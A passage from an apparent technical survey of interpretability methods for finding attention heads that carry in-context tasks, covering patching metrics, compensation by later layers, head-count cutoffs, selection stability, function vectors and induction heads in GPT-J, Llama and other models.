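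Measuring effects by probability has caused researchers to miss real heads. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right name in indirect object identification. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The experimenters counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for these heads meant below −0.027. One of the two had an effect of −0.022, so it was missed. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and both heads were missed. The logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's, revealed both heads in both experiments.

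The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that favours all names equally, which would raise the right name's probability without helping to choose between the two. But it requires choosing a wrong answer, which is easy when a sentence contains two names and much harder for "hot →", where thousands of words are wrong. A patch that only damages the model can also look like an improvement if it lowers the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they advise computing several measures and checking the right and wrong answers separately. For antonyms, the logarithm of the right answer's probability is a convenient second measure. It needs no wrong answer and shows differences between small probabilities clearly, though it barely changes once the right answer is already likely.

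### Heads that oppose the right answer

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* gives the most detailed evidence so far that heads which respond to the task can work against it. The experiments used three small Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. One set of rules used comparisons, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7". The other depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

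The first step selected 20 to 30 heads for each model and set of rules, mainly by how much the labels in the examples changed each head's direct effect towards the right label. The second step used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and patched each head along its direct path to the output. A head counted as a "writer" if patching it moved the output towards the clean prompt's answer by at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts' outputs, and as a "canceller" if patching it moved the output at least 5% the other way. Across the six combinations of model and rules, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted under both sets of rules.

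With these roles fixed, the last step was to set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The middle columns show the change in the right label's log-probability minus the wrong label's, which equals the change in logit difference.

| Model and rules | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy gain without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 6.8 points |
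| 1B, comparison | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 2.4 points |
| 1.4B, comparison | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 4.6 points |
| 410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 3.4 points |
| 1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 3.6 points |
| 1.4B, divisibility | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 3.6 points |

Removing the cancellers made all three models more accurate under both sets of rules. In the smallest model, under the comparison rules, removing both groups together had no effect on average. An experimenter who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these 14 heads did not matter.

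Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect, so that harmful heads count too, doesn't solve the problem. Under the comparison rules, the top 20 heads in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. Under the divisibility rules, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The type of ablation also mattered. In the 1B model under the divisibility rules, zeroing the writers cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing their outputs with their means for the task raised it to 63.4%. The logit difference, averaged over prompts, fell in both cases. It can fall while accuracy rises if a few answers get much worse and many borderline ones become correct.

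These numbers may not hold for function-vector heads in general. The models chose the right one of two labels only 55% to 61% of the time, so they could barely do the tasks, and Todd and colleagues excluded tasks that a model can't do. The heads were also selected by a method other than AIE, and nobody has yet measured how much the two selections overlap. Whether a head is a canceller can also depend on the task. In the 410M model, the group that opposed the right label under the comparison rules supported the right answer on antonyms, where removing the group lowered that answer's logit by 1.56.

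### Compensation by later layers

Ablation understates what a head normally does if other components make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach a model to compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, about 70% of the lost effect came back. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text and found imperfect compensation for many later-layer heads, in models of various sizes and families.

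Indirect object identification shows how large the distortion can be. Three heads in GPT-2 small, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

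The usual explanation is that backups switch on when the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing needs to switch on. In their account, some later components always oppose an earlier one in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. They write a later component's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose defined above, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier component, and $\gamma$ is negative for a component that opposes it. A backup that switched on at some threshold would produce a bend in the graph instead of a straight line. They fitted lines at three doses and predicted the contributions at two doses in between, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the earlier signal and 16 reinforced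 it.

This is good evidence for standing opposition in true-or-false questions, but weaker evidence for a general account of compensation. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the share that opposed the signal may not be typical. On indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and the other three may work differently.

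If a later component normally opposes a head in proportion to the head's signal, this would affect restoring as well as ablation. Inserting the clean signal into a corrupted run would also increase the opposition, so the head's AIE would be lower than its direct contribution.

### Patching heads together

When heads back each other up or depend on each other, one option is to patch several at once. GPT-J has 100,128 pairs of heads, so testing them all on the prompts that Todd and colleagues used would take about 45 million patched runs. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure each other head's ablation effect with the known set in place and again with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. When the known set was the three name movers, this ranking picked out the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where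 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

The same design should work for restoring. One could patch in the means of the top few heads, then patch each remaining head on top of them. A head that needs a partner would show an effect once the partner was patched in. The ordinary AIE misses such heads.

However, a joint effect measures the whole group, and one can't simply divide it among the members. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared patching several neighbouring feed-forward layers together with patching each one alone and adding up the effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may keep corrupted information from passing between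 them.

### States that the model never reaches by itself

A patched run combines one head's output from clean prompts with other heads' outputs from a corrupted prompt, and this combination may never occur on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how a patch can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Their example is a small circuit that takes four numbers and computes three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

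$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

If the units add up to more than zero, the circuit outputs class A. Natural inputs take only the four values in the first rows of the table.

| Input | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
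| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input plus the mean difference between classes: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the mean difference makes the circuit classify the first class B input as class A. But the whole effect comes through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input, so the result doesn't show how the circuit normally recognises class A. Inserting the class A mean itself, which is closer to mean-activation patching, fails because the circuit recognises both class A inputs but not their average. A mean patch can therefore produce a false positive or a false negative.

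We don't know how often this happens with attention heads. Grant and colleagues measured three other kinds of intervention in real models, including adding a mean difference, and all three moved the model's internal states away from their natural range. This doesn't undermine a claim about the model's behaviour if the change doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states lie from natural ones and repeating the patch in varied contexts.

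The shuffled prompts at least avoid a related problem, which is that random noise can disrupt a head's normal attention pattern, because they consist of ordinary words in a familiar layout. On clean name sentences, GPT-2 small's name mover heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, adding random noise to a name made these heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other, while swapping one name for the other preserved their usual pattern.

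Matched controls help show whether an effect is specific to the component being tested. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that came from similar layers to the name movers and whose removal did about as much damage and changed the output by a similar amount. When they used the 16 best matches instead of the name movers, their score for finding the backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, so damage alone is not enough to identify the backups. A comparable control for the AIE would insert the head's mean from a different task, such as capitals, into an antonym prompt. If this made "cold" as likely as inserting the antonym mean did, the head's high score would not be evidence that it carries the antonym task.

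## How many heads to keep

Ranking heads by AIE puts them in order, but doesn't determine where to stop. GPT-J's list has 448 entries, and an experimenter who wants the heads that carry task information has to cut it somewhere. The cutoff also affects later experiments, because researchers usually add up the kept heads' mean outputs for a task to make a single vector, called a function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

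Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of kept heads. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt with no examples can make the model perform task $t$, so experimenters often judge a cutoff by how well the resulting vector does this.

### Ten heads in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues chose how many heads to keep for GPT-J by building function vectors from different numbers of top-ranked heads and adding each vector to prompts with no examples. On most of the 18 tasks they tested, accuracy began to level off at around ten heads, so they kept ten. On some tasks accuracy kept rising as they added more, so ten is a compromise between tasks and doesn't mark a natural boundary in the model.

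For larger models they scaled the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads:

| Model | Heads in total | Heads kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The number of heads kept is only roughly proportional to the total number in the model. Keeping the same share as in GPT-J would have meant 36 heads in Llama 2 13B and 63 in GPT-NeoX, but the number used was 50 for both.

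Later work has often reused these numbers without repeating the test. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) kept 20 heads in every model, citing Todd and colleagues' choice for 7B models. That is 2.0% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and 3.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) kept ten of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, or 4.8%. Yin and Steinhardt kept a fixed share, the top 2%.

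### A head-count test in vision-language models

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested the cutoff in more detail in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, using two models that take in both images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. Each clean prompt gave four examples of one relation, such as "above", and each example was an image with a question and answer. The model then had to name the object in the same relation to a given object in a fifth image. In the corrupted prompts, the four examples illustrated four different relations.

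They calculated the AIE separately for each relation and kept the top ten heads for each. To check whether ten was a good number, they built function vectors with every head count from 1 to 50 and measured accuracy without examples on artificial images of six objects. For all four relations, accuracy rose quickly, peaked at roughly 6 to 12 heads, and then gradually declined. In GPT-J, adding more heads also stopped helping on most tasks, but Todd and colleagues did not report a general decline.

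Fu and colleagues propose that too few heads leave out relational information, while too many add irrelevant output. This is plausible, but adding heads usually changes the function vector's length as well as its content, because each head contributes another vector to the sum. A vector that is too long could disrupt the model's output even if every head in it is relevant. Davidson and colleagues found that length can matter, since adding the same function vector twice sometimes raised accuracy about as much as adding two vectors from different kinds of prompt. Rescaling every vector in the sweep to the same length would separate the two explanations.

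The exact position of the peak is also uncertain because the models' accuracy is low. On the artificial images, OpenFlamingo was right only 9.7% of the time even with four examples, and Qwen3-VL 26.8%. At an accuracy of about 10%, a test on 1,000 images has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point difference between eight heads and twelve could be noise. The evidence that a small set works better than a set of 50 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular small number.

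### Rules for choosing a cutoff

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues stopped adding heads where accuracy levels off. An experimenter can make this precise by taking the smallest number of heads whose accuracy is within, say, two points of the best. The experimenter must then assume that the accuracy of the added vector is a good measure of whether the heads carry the task, and decide what to do when tasks level off at different numbers of heads.

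Keeping a fixed share of heads takes less compute because it needs no sweep, but it assumes that the number of relevant heads grows in proportion to the total, whereas keeping a fixed number assumes that it doesn't grow. Neither method allows for differences in how concentrated the effect is. In Llama 3.2 3B, Davidson and colleagues' top 20 heads had a mean score of 0.014 for prompts with examples and 0.0036 for prompts with written instructions. They conclude that information from instructions is more spread out. If so, a cutoff of 20 heads leaves out a larger share of the information from instructions than of the information from examples.

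A score threshold, such as keeping every head with an AIE above 0.01, lets the number of heads vary. But a gain of one percentage point doesn't mean the same thing in every model, because the possible gain depends on how likely the right answer was before patching. Noise can also push heads above the threshold. If no head had any real effect and each AIE had a standard error of 0.005, about 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 117 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120 would still score above 0.01 by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.015 would reduce these numbers to about 0.6 and 7. The threshold should therefore be stricter in models with more heads, and one can set it only after estimating the noise.

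Comparing the top heads with the same number of random heads tests whether the ranking is informative. It is a weak guide to how many heads to keep, because most heads have almost no effect and a random set is easy to beat. In Llama 3.2 3B, the median head's score was about 0.0000004. The top 64 heads could beat 64 random heads even if 50 of the top 64 did nothing.

The most careful option is to choose the number of heads on prompts that were not used for the ranking, then test the final set on a third group of prompts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) did this in a search for the heads a vision-language model uses to choose the next panel to move to. It ranked heads on the first group of prompt pairs and tried sets of different sizes on the second, requiring a success rate of 80%. No size met the requirement, and the best, 64 heads, reached 44%. On the third group, patching those 64 heads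 changed the next panel in 61.9% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. Although the set did far better than random heads, it had failed the paper's own requirement, and the paper concluded that the choice is spread over many heads.

This approach assumes that all three groups of prompts resemble the cases of interest. It protects against overfitting to particular prompts, but not against overfitting to a feature that all the prompts share.

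### One set for all tasks or one for each

Todd and colleagues use one set of heads for every task, while Fu and colleagues choose a new set for each relation. A single set can leave out the best head for one task, as in the earlier example with capitals. The invented effects below show what an experimenter who keeps two heads can lose this way.

| Head | Antonyms | Capitals | Past tense | French | AIE |
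|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.050 |
| Q | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| R | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The overall ranking keeps P and Q and drops R, the most important head for French. A separate ranking for French keeps R and P. If the heads' effects are additive, R and P together raise the probability of the right answer by 0.16, twice as much as P and Q do.

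Averaging over more tasks lowers a specialised head's AIE. With 18 tasks, a head that adds 18 percentage points on one task and nothing on the others has an AIE of 0.01, so it ranks below a head that adds 1.5 points on every task. The ranking also depends on which tasks are included. If the experimenter replaced antonyms in the table with a second French task on which the heads had the same effects as on the first, R's AIE would rise to 0.05 and R would rank above Q.

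Using one set of heads for all tasks is reasonable for GPT-J, where much the same heads stand out on each task, but riskier for Llama 3.1 8B, where they vary. Choosing a separate set for each task makes the estimates noisier. A head's standard error, estimated earlier at about 0.005 over 450 prompts, rises to 0.02 when each ranking uses only one task's 25 prompts, and most of the differences the experimenter is trying to measure are smaller than that.

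Choosing heads separately for each task also doesn't ensure that their outputs are specific to that task. Fu and colleagues selected the heads for each relation independently, but in OpenFlamingo the function vectors for "above" and "below" still had a cosine similarity of 0.94. In Qwen3-VL the similarity was 0.01.

If the aim is to find heads that serve one task and no others, the ranking itself can take the other tasks into account. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) scores a head $h$ by the damage that removing it does to the target task, minus the greatest damage it does to any other task:

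$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

The experimenters selected five heads for each combination of model and question type. In a Llama model, removing the five heads for digit questions lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.545 on those questions and by at most 0.014 on any other type. The five heads for dates were much less specific. Removing them lowered the log-probability by 1.206 on date questions and by 0.721 on the next most affected type. Of 18 combinations, 13 passed cleanly, two passed with broader damage and three failed. These scores come from ablation, but the same comparison between tasks would work with each head's average CIE on each task.

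### Sampling error near the cutoff

Sampling error can easily change which heads fall just inside the cutoff. Suppose the tenth and eleventh heads have true effects of 0.012 and 0.010, and each measured AIE has an independent standard error of 0.005. The eleventh head will then have the higher measured AIE about 39% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 13,500 corrupted prompts instead of 450.

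These figures depend on the assumption that a head's effect varies by 0.1 from prompt to prompt, and the true spread may be smaller. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the spread of exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, though for connections between components rather than whole heads. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If the same were true of heads, a head with a mean effect of 0.01 would vary by only about 0.005, and 450 prompts would be enough to settle most close cases. But they measured one type of task at a time, while the AIE averages over very different tasks, which adds variation.

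To see how sampling error affects the final selection, Méloux and colleagues generated 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole selection on each. They did this for three tasks and three models. They compared the selected sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of $k$ heads that share $s$ of them,

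$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}$$

The average index was 0.561. Two sets of ten heads with that index would share about seven. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a result stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which would mean sharing about nine heads in ten.

The 0.561 probably overstates the problem for mean-activation patching, because the selections relied on a fast approximation that estimates effects from gradients. In GPT-2 small, the approximate scores varied much more relative to their means than the exact ones did, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives further evidence that the approximation causes part of the instability. Across four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000, a more principled gradient-based score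 gave selections that overlapped at least as much, and often more. Still, as Méloux and colleagues point out, a small change in a score can change the selected set in any method that averages over a limited number of prompts and then applies a cutoff.

There is little direct evidence on how stable an AIE ranking is. *Attention Mean Fields* ranked heads differently, by how far a head's average output for a task differs from its average on general text. In Gemma 2 2B, the top ten heads under this ranking shared seven to ten members across three splits of the data (a Jaccard index of 0.54 to 1). The paper kept the AIE selection fixed for each task, so its results don't show whether that selection would have been more or less stable. Davidson and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and setting with only one random seed.

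Resampling can also replace the fixed cutoff. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image classifiers, includes a component only if its probability of being selected under random changes to the data exceeds a threshold, and leaves borderline components undecided. To apply this to heads, an experimenter would recompute the ranking on many resampled sets of prompts, count how often each head made the top ten, and keep those that did so in, say, at least 90% of cases. The experimenter can reuse the measured CIEs, so the resampling needs no further patched runs unless it also redraws the clean prompts used to compute the means. The final set may then have seven heads instead of ten, but it depends less on which prompts happened to be sampled.

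*CircuitSteer* (2026) selects connections inside Gemma 2 2B and combines them into vectors that steer the model away from toxic or sycophantic answers. The connections selected from two random draws of the data overlapped only partly, with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the resulting vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. Averaging over many components makes the vector insensitive to which borderline ones are included, and something similar may hold for function vectors. An experimenter who only needs a working vector can probably accept a tenth head that changes from one sample to the next, but a claim that a particular head carries task information requires that head to be selected consistently.

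### Ranking and testing on the same prompts

Heads rank near the top partly because they have large effects and partly because noise raised their scores. Their average score on the prompts used for ranking is therefore higher than their true average effect, even if the ranking is useful.

If none of the 448 heads had any effect and the experimenter ranked them on 25 prompts, with a standard error of 0.02 per head, the ten highest scores would average about 0.048, close to the real top score in GPT-J. On new prompts, the same ten heads would average zero. With 450 prompts and a standard error of 0.005, the average of the ten highest scores would fall to about 0.012. When some heads have real effects, the highest scores are still too high, but by a smaller proportion.

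Choosing the number of heads can introduce the same error. If an experimenter tries 50 cutoffs and reports the best accuracy, part of that accuracy is luck, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used to rank the heads or choose the cutoff. A claim that the heads work across tasks also requires testing them on tasks that weren't used to select them, because heads selected on antonym prompts may work on new antonym prompts but fail on other tasks.

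*HydraHead* (2026) also treats its ranking of heads as exploratory. It selects heads using only eight prompts that ask the model to find a fact planted in a text, then confirms the selection with a separate experiment that disables the chosen heads together.

### Why the best heads may not make the best set

Ranking heads by their individual effects can select the wrong set, even when each effect is measured perfectly, because the effects depend on one another. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) criticises one-by-one selection for ignoring this dependence. In the invented example below, heads A and B duplicate each other, as in an OR gate, while D and E work only together, as in an AND gate. C contributes separately.

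| Heads patched | Rise in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.06 |
| B | 0.05 |
| C | 0.04 |
| D | 0.00 |
| E | 0.00 |
| A and B | 0.06 |
| A and C | 0.10 |
| D and E | 0.12 |

The two highest-ranked heads are A and B, but B adds nothing once A is included. The pair A and C does better, and the best pair is the two lowest-ranked heads.

Testing every set isn't feasible, because GPT-J has about $8 \times 10^{19}$ sets of ten heads. A faster method is to build the set one head at a time, adding whichever head helps most alongside those already chosen. Selecting ten heads this way takes 4,435 tests per corrupted prompt, compared with 448 for the ordinary ranking. In the example, this method would select A and then C, avoiding the duplicate. It would still miss D and E, since neither helps until the other is present.

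When a set is small, an experimenter can test all of its subsets. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* does this for its sets of five heads, which each have 31 non-empty subsets, whereas a set of ten has 1,023. This can show that two heads in the set duplicate each other, but it can't find useful heads outside the set. To search more widely, the same paper disables random groups of heads, 32 at a time in the main experiment, and uses a regression to estimate which 20 heads best account for the damage. This tests each head alongside many different combinations of other disabled heads, but the regression gives each head a single number, so it still treats their effects as additive.

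Heads can also depend on one another in sequence. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* selected 64 heads, of which 14 were "gaze heads", which read from the chosen panel but don't make the choice. When the experimenters patched the 64 heads again but held fixed the gaze heads' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, the patch had no effect. The selected heads had therefore influenced the answer only by changing what the gaze heads read. Patching the gaze heads' own outputs copied the answer from the other prompt in 100% of cases. A search for the set with the largest effect would have favoured these heads, and would have found where the model reads the answer instead of where it makes the choice.

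## Testing whether the selected heads carry the task

Heads with high AIEs may still not be enough to make a model do the task, and the model may not rely on them when it has good examples to work from. Researchers test the first possibility by adding the heads' combined output to a prompt that doesn't set the task, and the second by removing the heads while the model works from correct examples.

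### Adding a function vector

Todd and colleagues add the function vector $v_t$, the sum of the selected heads' mean outputs for task $t$, to the residual stream at the last token, after some layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenter counts how often the model's most probable next token is the right answer.

This test is partly independent of the ranking. The ranking replaces one head's output where it normally occurs, while the test replaces no outputs and instead adds the sum of the selected heads' mean outputs at a single layer. A head can score well in the ranking by slightly raising the right answer's probability, but the test counts a success only if the right answer becomes the most probable token. The test prompt can also be a bare query, which the ranking never used. However, both procedures use the same mean outputs. If those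 means contain an unintended feature of the prompts, as in the example with months, the heads could do well on both because of that feature.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, with the vector added about a third of the way through each model. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten correct examples, so 100% would mean the vector does as well as the examples.

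| Model | Vector added | No examples | Ten shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J | Whole-layer average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads therefore supply enough task information to replace the examples more than half of the time. The column without examples shows the harder test, since shuffled examples still give some clues to the task. On 34 further tasks, accuracy without examples was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

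Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Given the function vector but no examples, GPT-J gave the right capital 83.2% of the time but the right past tense only 19.7% of the time. The vector had little effect on a few other tasks, including finding synonyms and judging whether a film review is positive.

### Whole-layer averages and task vectors

Ten heads do better than the average of the whole residual stream, even though the stream contains the output of every head up to that layer. One reason is that the stream also contains much information unrelated to the task, such as the layout, and adding the average adds this a second time. Another is that a function vector can include the outputs of heads in later layers. Todd and colleagues added theirs at layer 9 of GPT-J, but two of the ten heads are in layers 12 and 24, so an average taken at layer 9 can't include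 them.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got much better results from the whole residual stream by replacing it instead of adding to it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and store the residual stream at the arrow after a chosen layer. This is the task vector.
2. Run the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples.
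3. Overwrite the residual stream at the arrow, after the same layer, with the stored vector.

The dummy query keeps the real query's answer out of the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, models given the vector instead of examples kept about 80–90% of their accuracy with examples, while models given the query alone reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer on separate data, and it was in the middle of each model.

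They also put the vector in conflict with the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples paired each letter with the next letter of the alphabet, but the inserted vector came from examples that turned letters into capitals. The model gave the capital 77% of the time. When the prompt's examples showed the past tense and the vector came from "-ing" examples, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. By the middle layers, then, the model relies mainly on the state at the last token and much less on the examples.

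This result supports looking for task information at the last token, but it can't show which heads put it there, because the vector contains everything at that position. It also suggests that the whole-layer average did badly in Todd and colleagues' test because of how they inserted it, not because it lacked the task information. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such a vector forms as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about the heads' summed output.

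### Why the effect vanishes in late layers

In Llama 2 70B, the effect of adding a function vector drops sharply after about layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that produces the answer. If the vector only favoured certain answer words, adding it near the end should work well, because little computation would remain to disturb it.

They support this with a short proof about antonyms. Suppose the vector worked by shifting the representation of a word $w$ to that of its opposite $w'$. The same shift would have to work in both directions:

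$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$, so the vector would have to be zero. A similar argument applies to weekdays, where moving forward seven times returns to the same day. But with a "next item" vector, GPT-J answers "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", while without the vector it repeats the query. This rules out a fixed shift between word representations, though it doesn't show what the later layers do.

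Part of the late drop may occur simply because the residual stream's norm usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed norm has less influence near the end. Measuring the drop again with the vector rescaled at each layer would show how much of it remains.

### More than a list of likely answers

One can convert a function vector directly into a probability for every token, as if it were the model's final state. GPT-J's vector for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" as the top words, and the vector for plurals gives plural nouns. The vector might then be no more than a list of plausible answers. (The English-to-French vector gives nonsense, which already counts against this.)

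To test the idea, Todd and colleagues optimised two kinds of new vector. One matched the function vector's probabilities for its top 100 tokens, and the other matched them for all roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. They then used these vectors in place of the function vector on prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Copy matching top 100 tokens | Copy matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
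| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, French and capitalising, the top 100 tokens recover almost none of the effect, so the vector must contain something beyond its most likely words. The last column is harder to interpret because matching 50,000 probabilities constrains the 4,096 numbers in a GPT-J vector so tightly that the copy may be close to the original. The good result for French therefore doesn't mean that a list of words would be enough to reproduce the effect.

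Capitals are the exception, since promoting city names in general would help considerably with the task. The function vector still favours the answer to the particular query, though. When GPT-J processed "South Africa", adding the vector raised the log-probability of " Pret" (for "Pretoria") by 4.7, making it about 110 times as likely. The log-probability of "London" rose by 1.3, making it less than four times as likely, so something in the model combined the vector with the country.

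Some function vectors can also be added and subtracted to make vectors for new tasks. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for the capital of the first country, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. In GPT-J, the resulting vector gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms, where it was right 7% of the time, compared with 25% for examples in the prompt. Some function vectors, but not all, may have separable parts for choosing an item and transforming it.

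### Induction heads

None of this shows that a model uses the selected heads when it has real examples. An older explanation, proposed by Olsson and colleagues in 2022, is that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie", which followed the first "Marie", and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" again. But copying alone can't explain how a model answers "cold" when "cold" appears nowhere in the prompt.

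Yin and Steinhardt measure induction on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Random tokens have no meaning, so the only way to predict the second half is to use the repetition. A head's induction score is the attention it pays, from each token in the second half, to the token that followed the earlier copy:

$$S_I(a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $r'_i$ is the repeat of token $r_i$, and $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the weight that head $a$ gives to $r_{i+1}$ when processing $r'_i$. The score is normalised to between 0 and 1 and averaged over 1,000 sequences.

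Todd and colleagues had already found that three of GPT-J's top ten heads behave this way, with scores of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31 on a similar measure. The score of 0.31 belongs to the outlying head in layer 24. The other seven heads also attend to the examples' answers, but they don't behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* similarly reports that heads that supported the right label gave 34–52% of their attention to the labels in the examples.

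In 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by AIE (function-vector heads) with the top 2% by induction score (induction heads). The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high by AIE. Removing a large group of induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry task information.

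### Removing the heads

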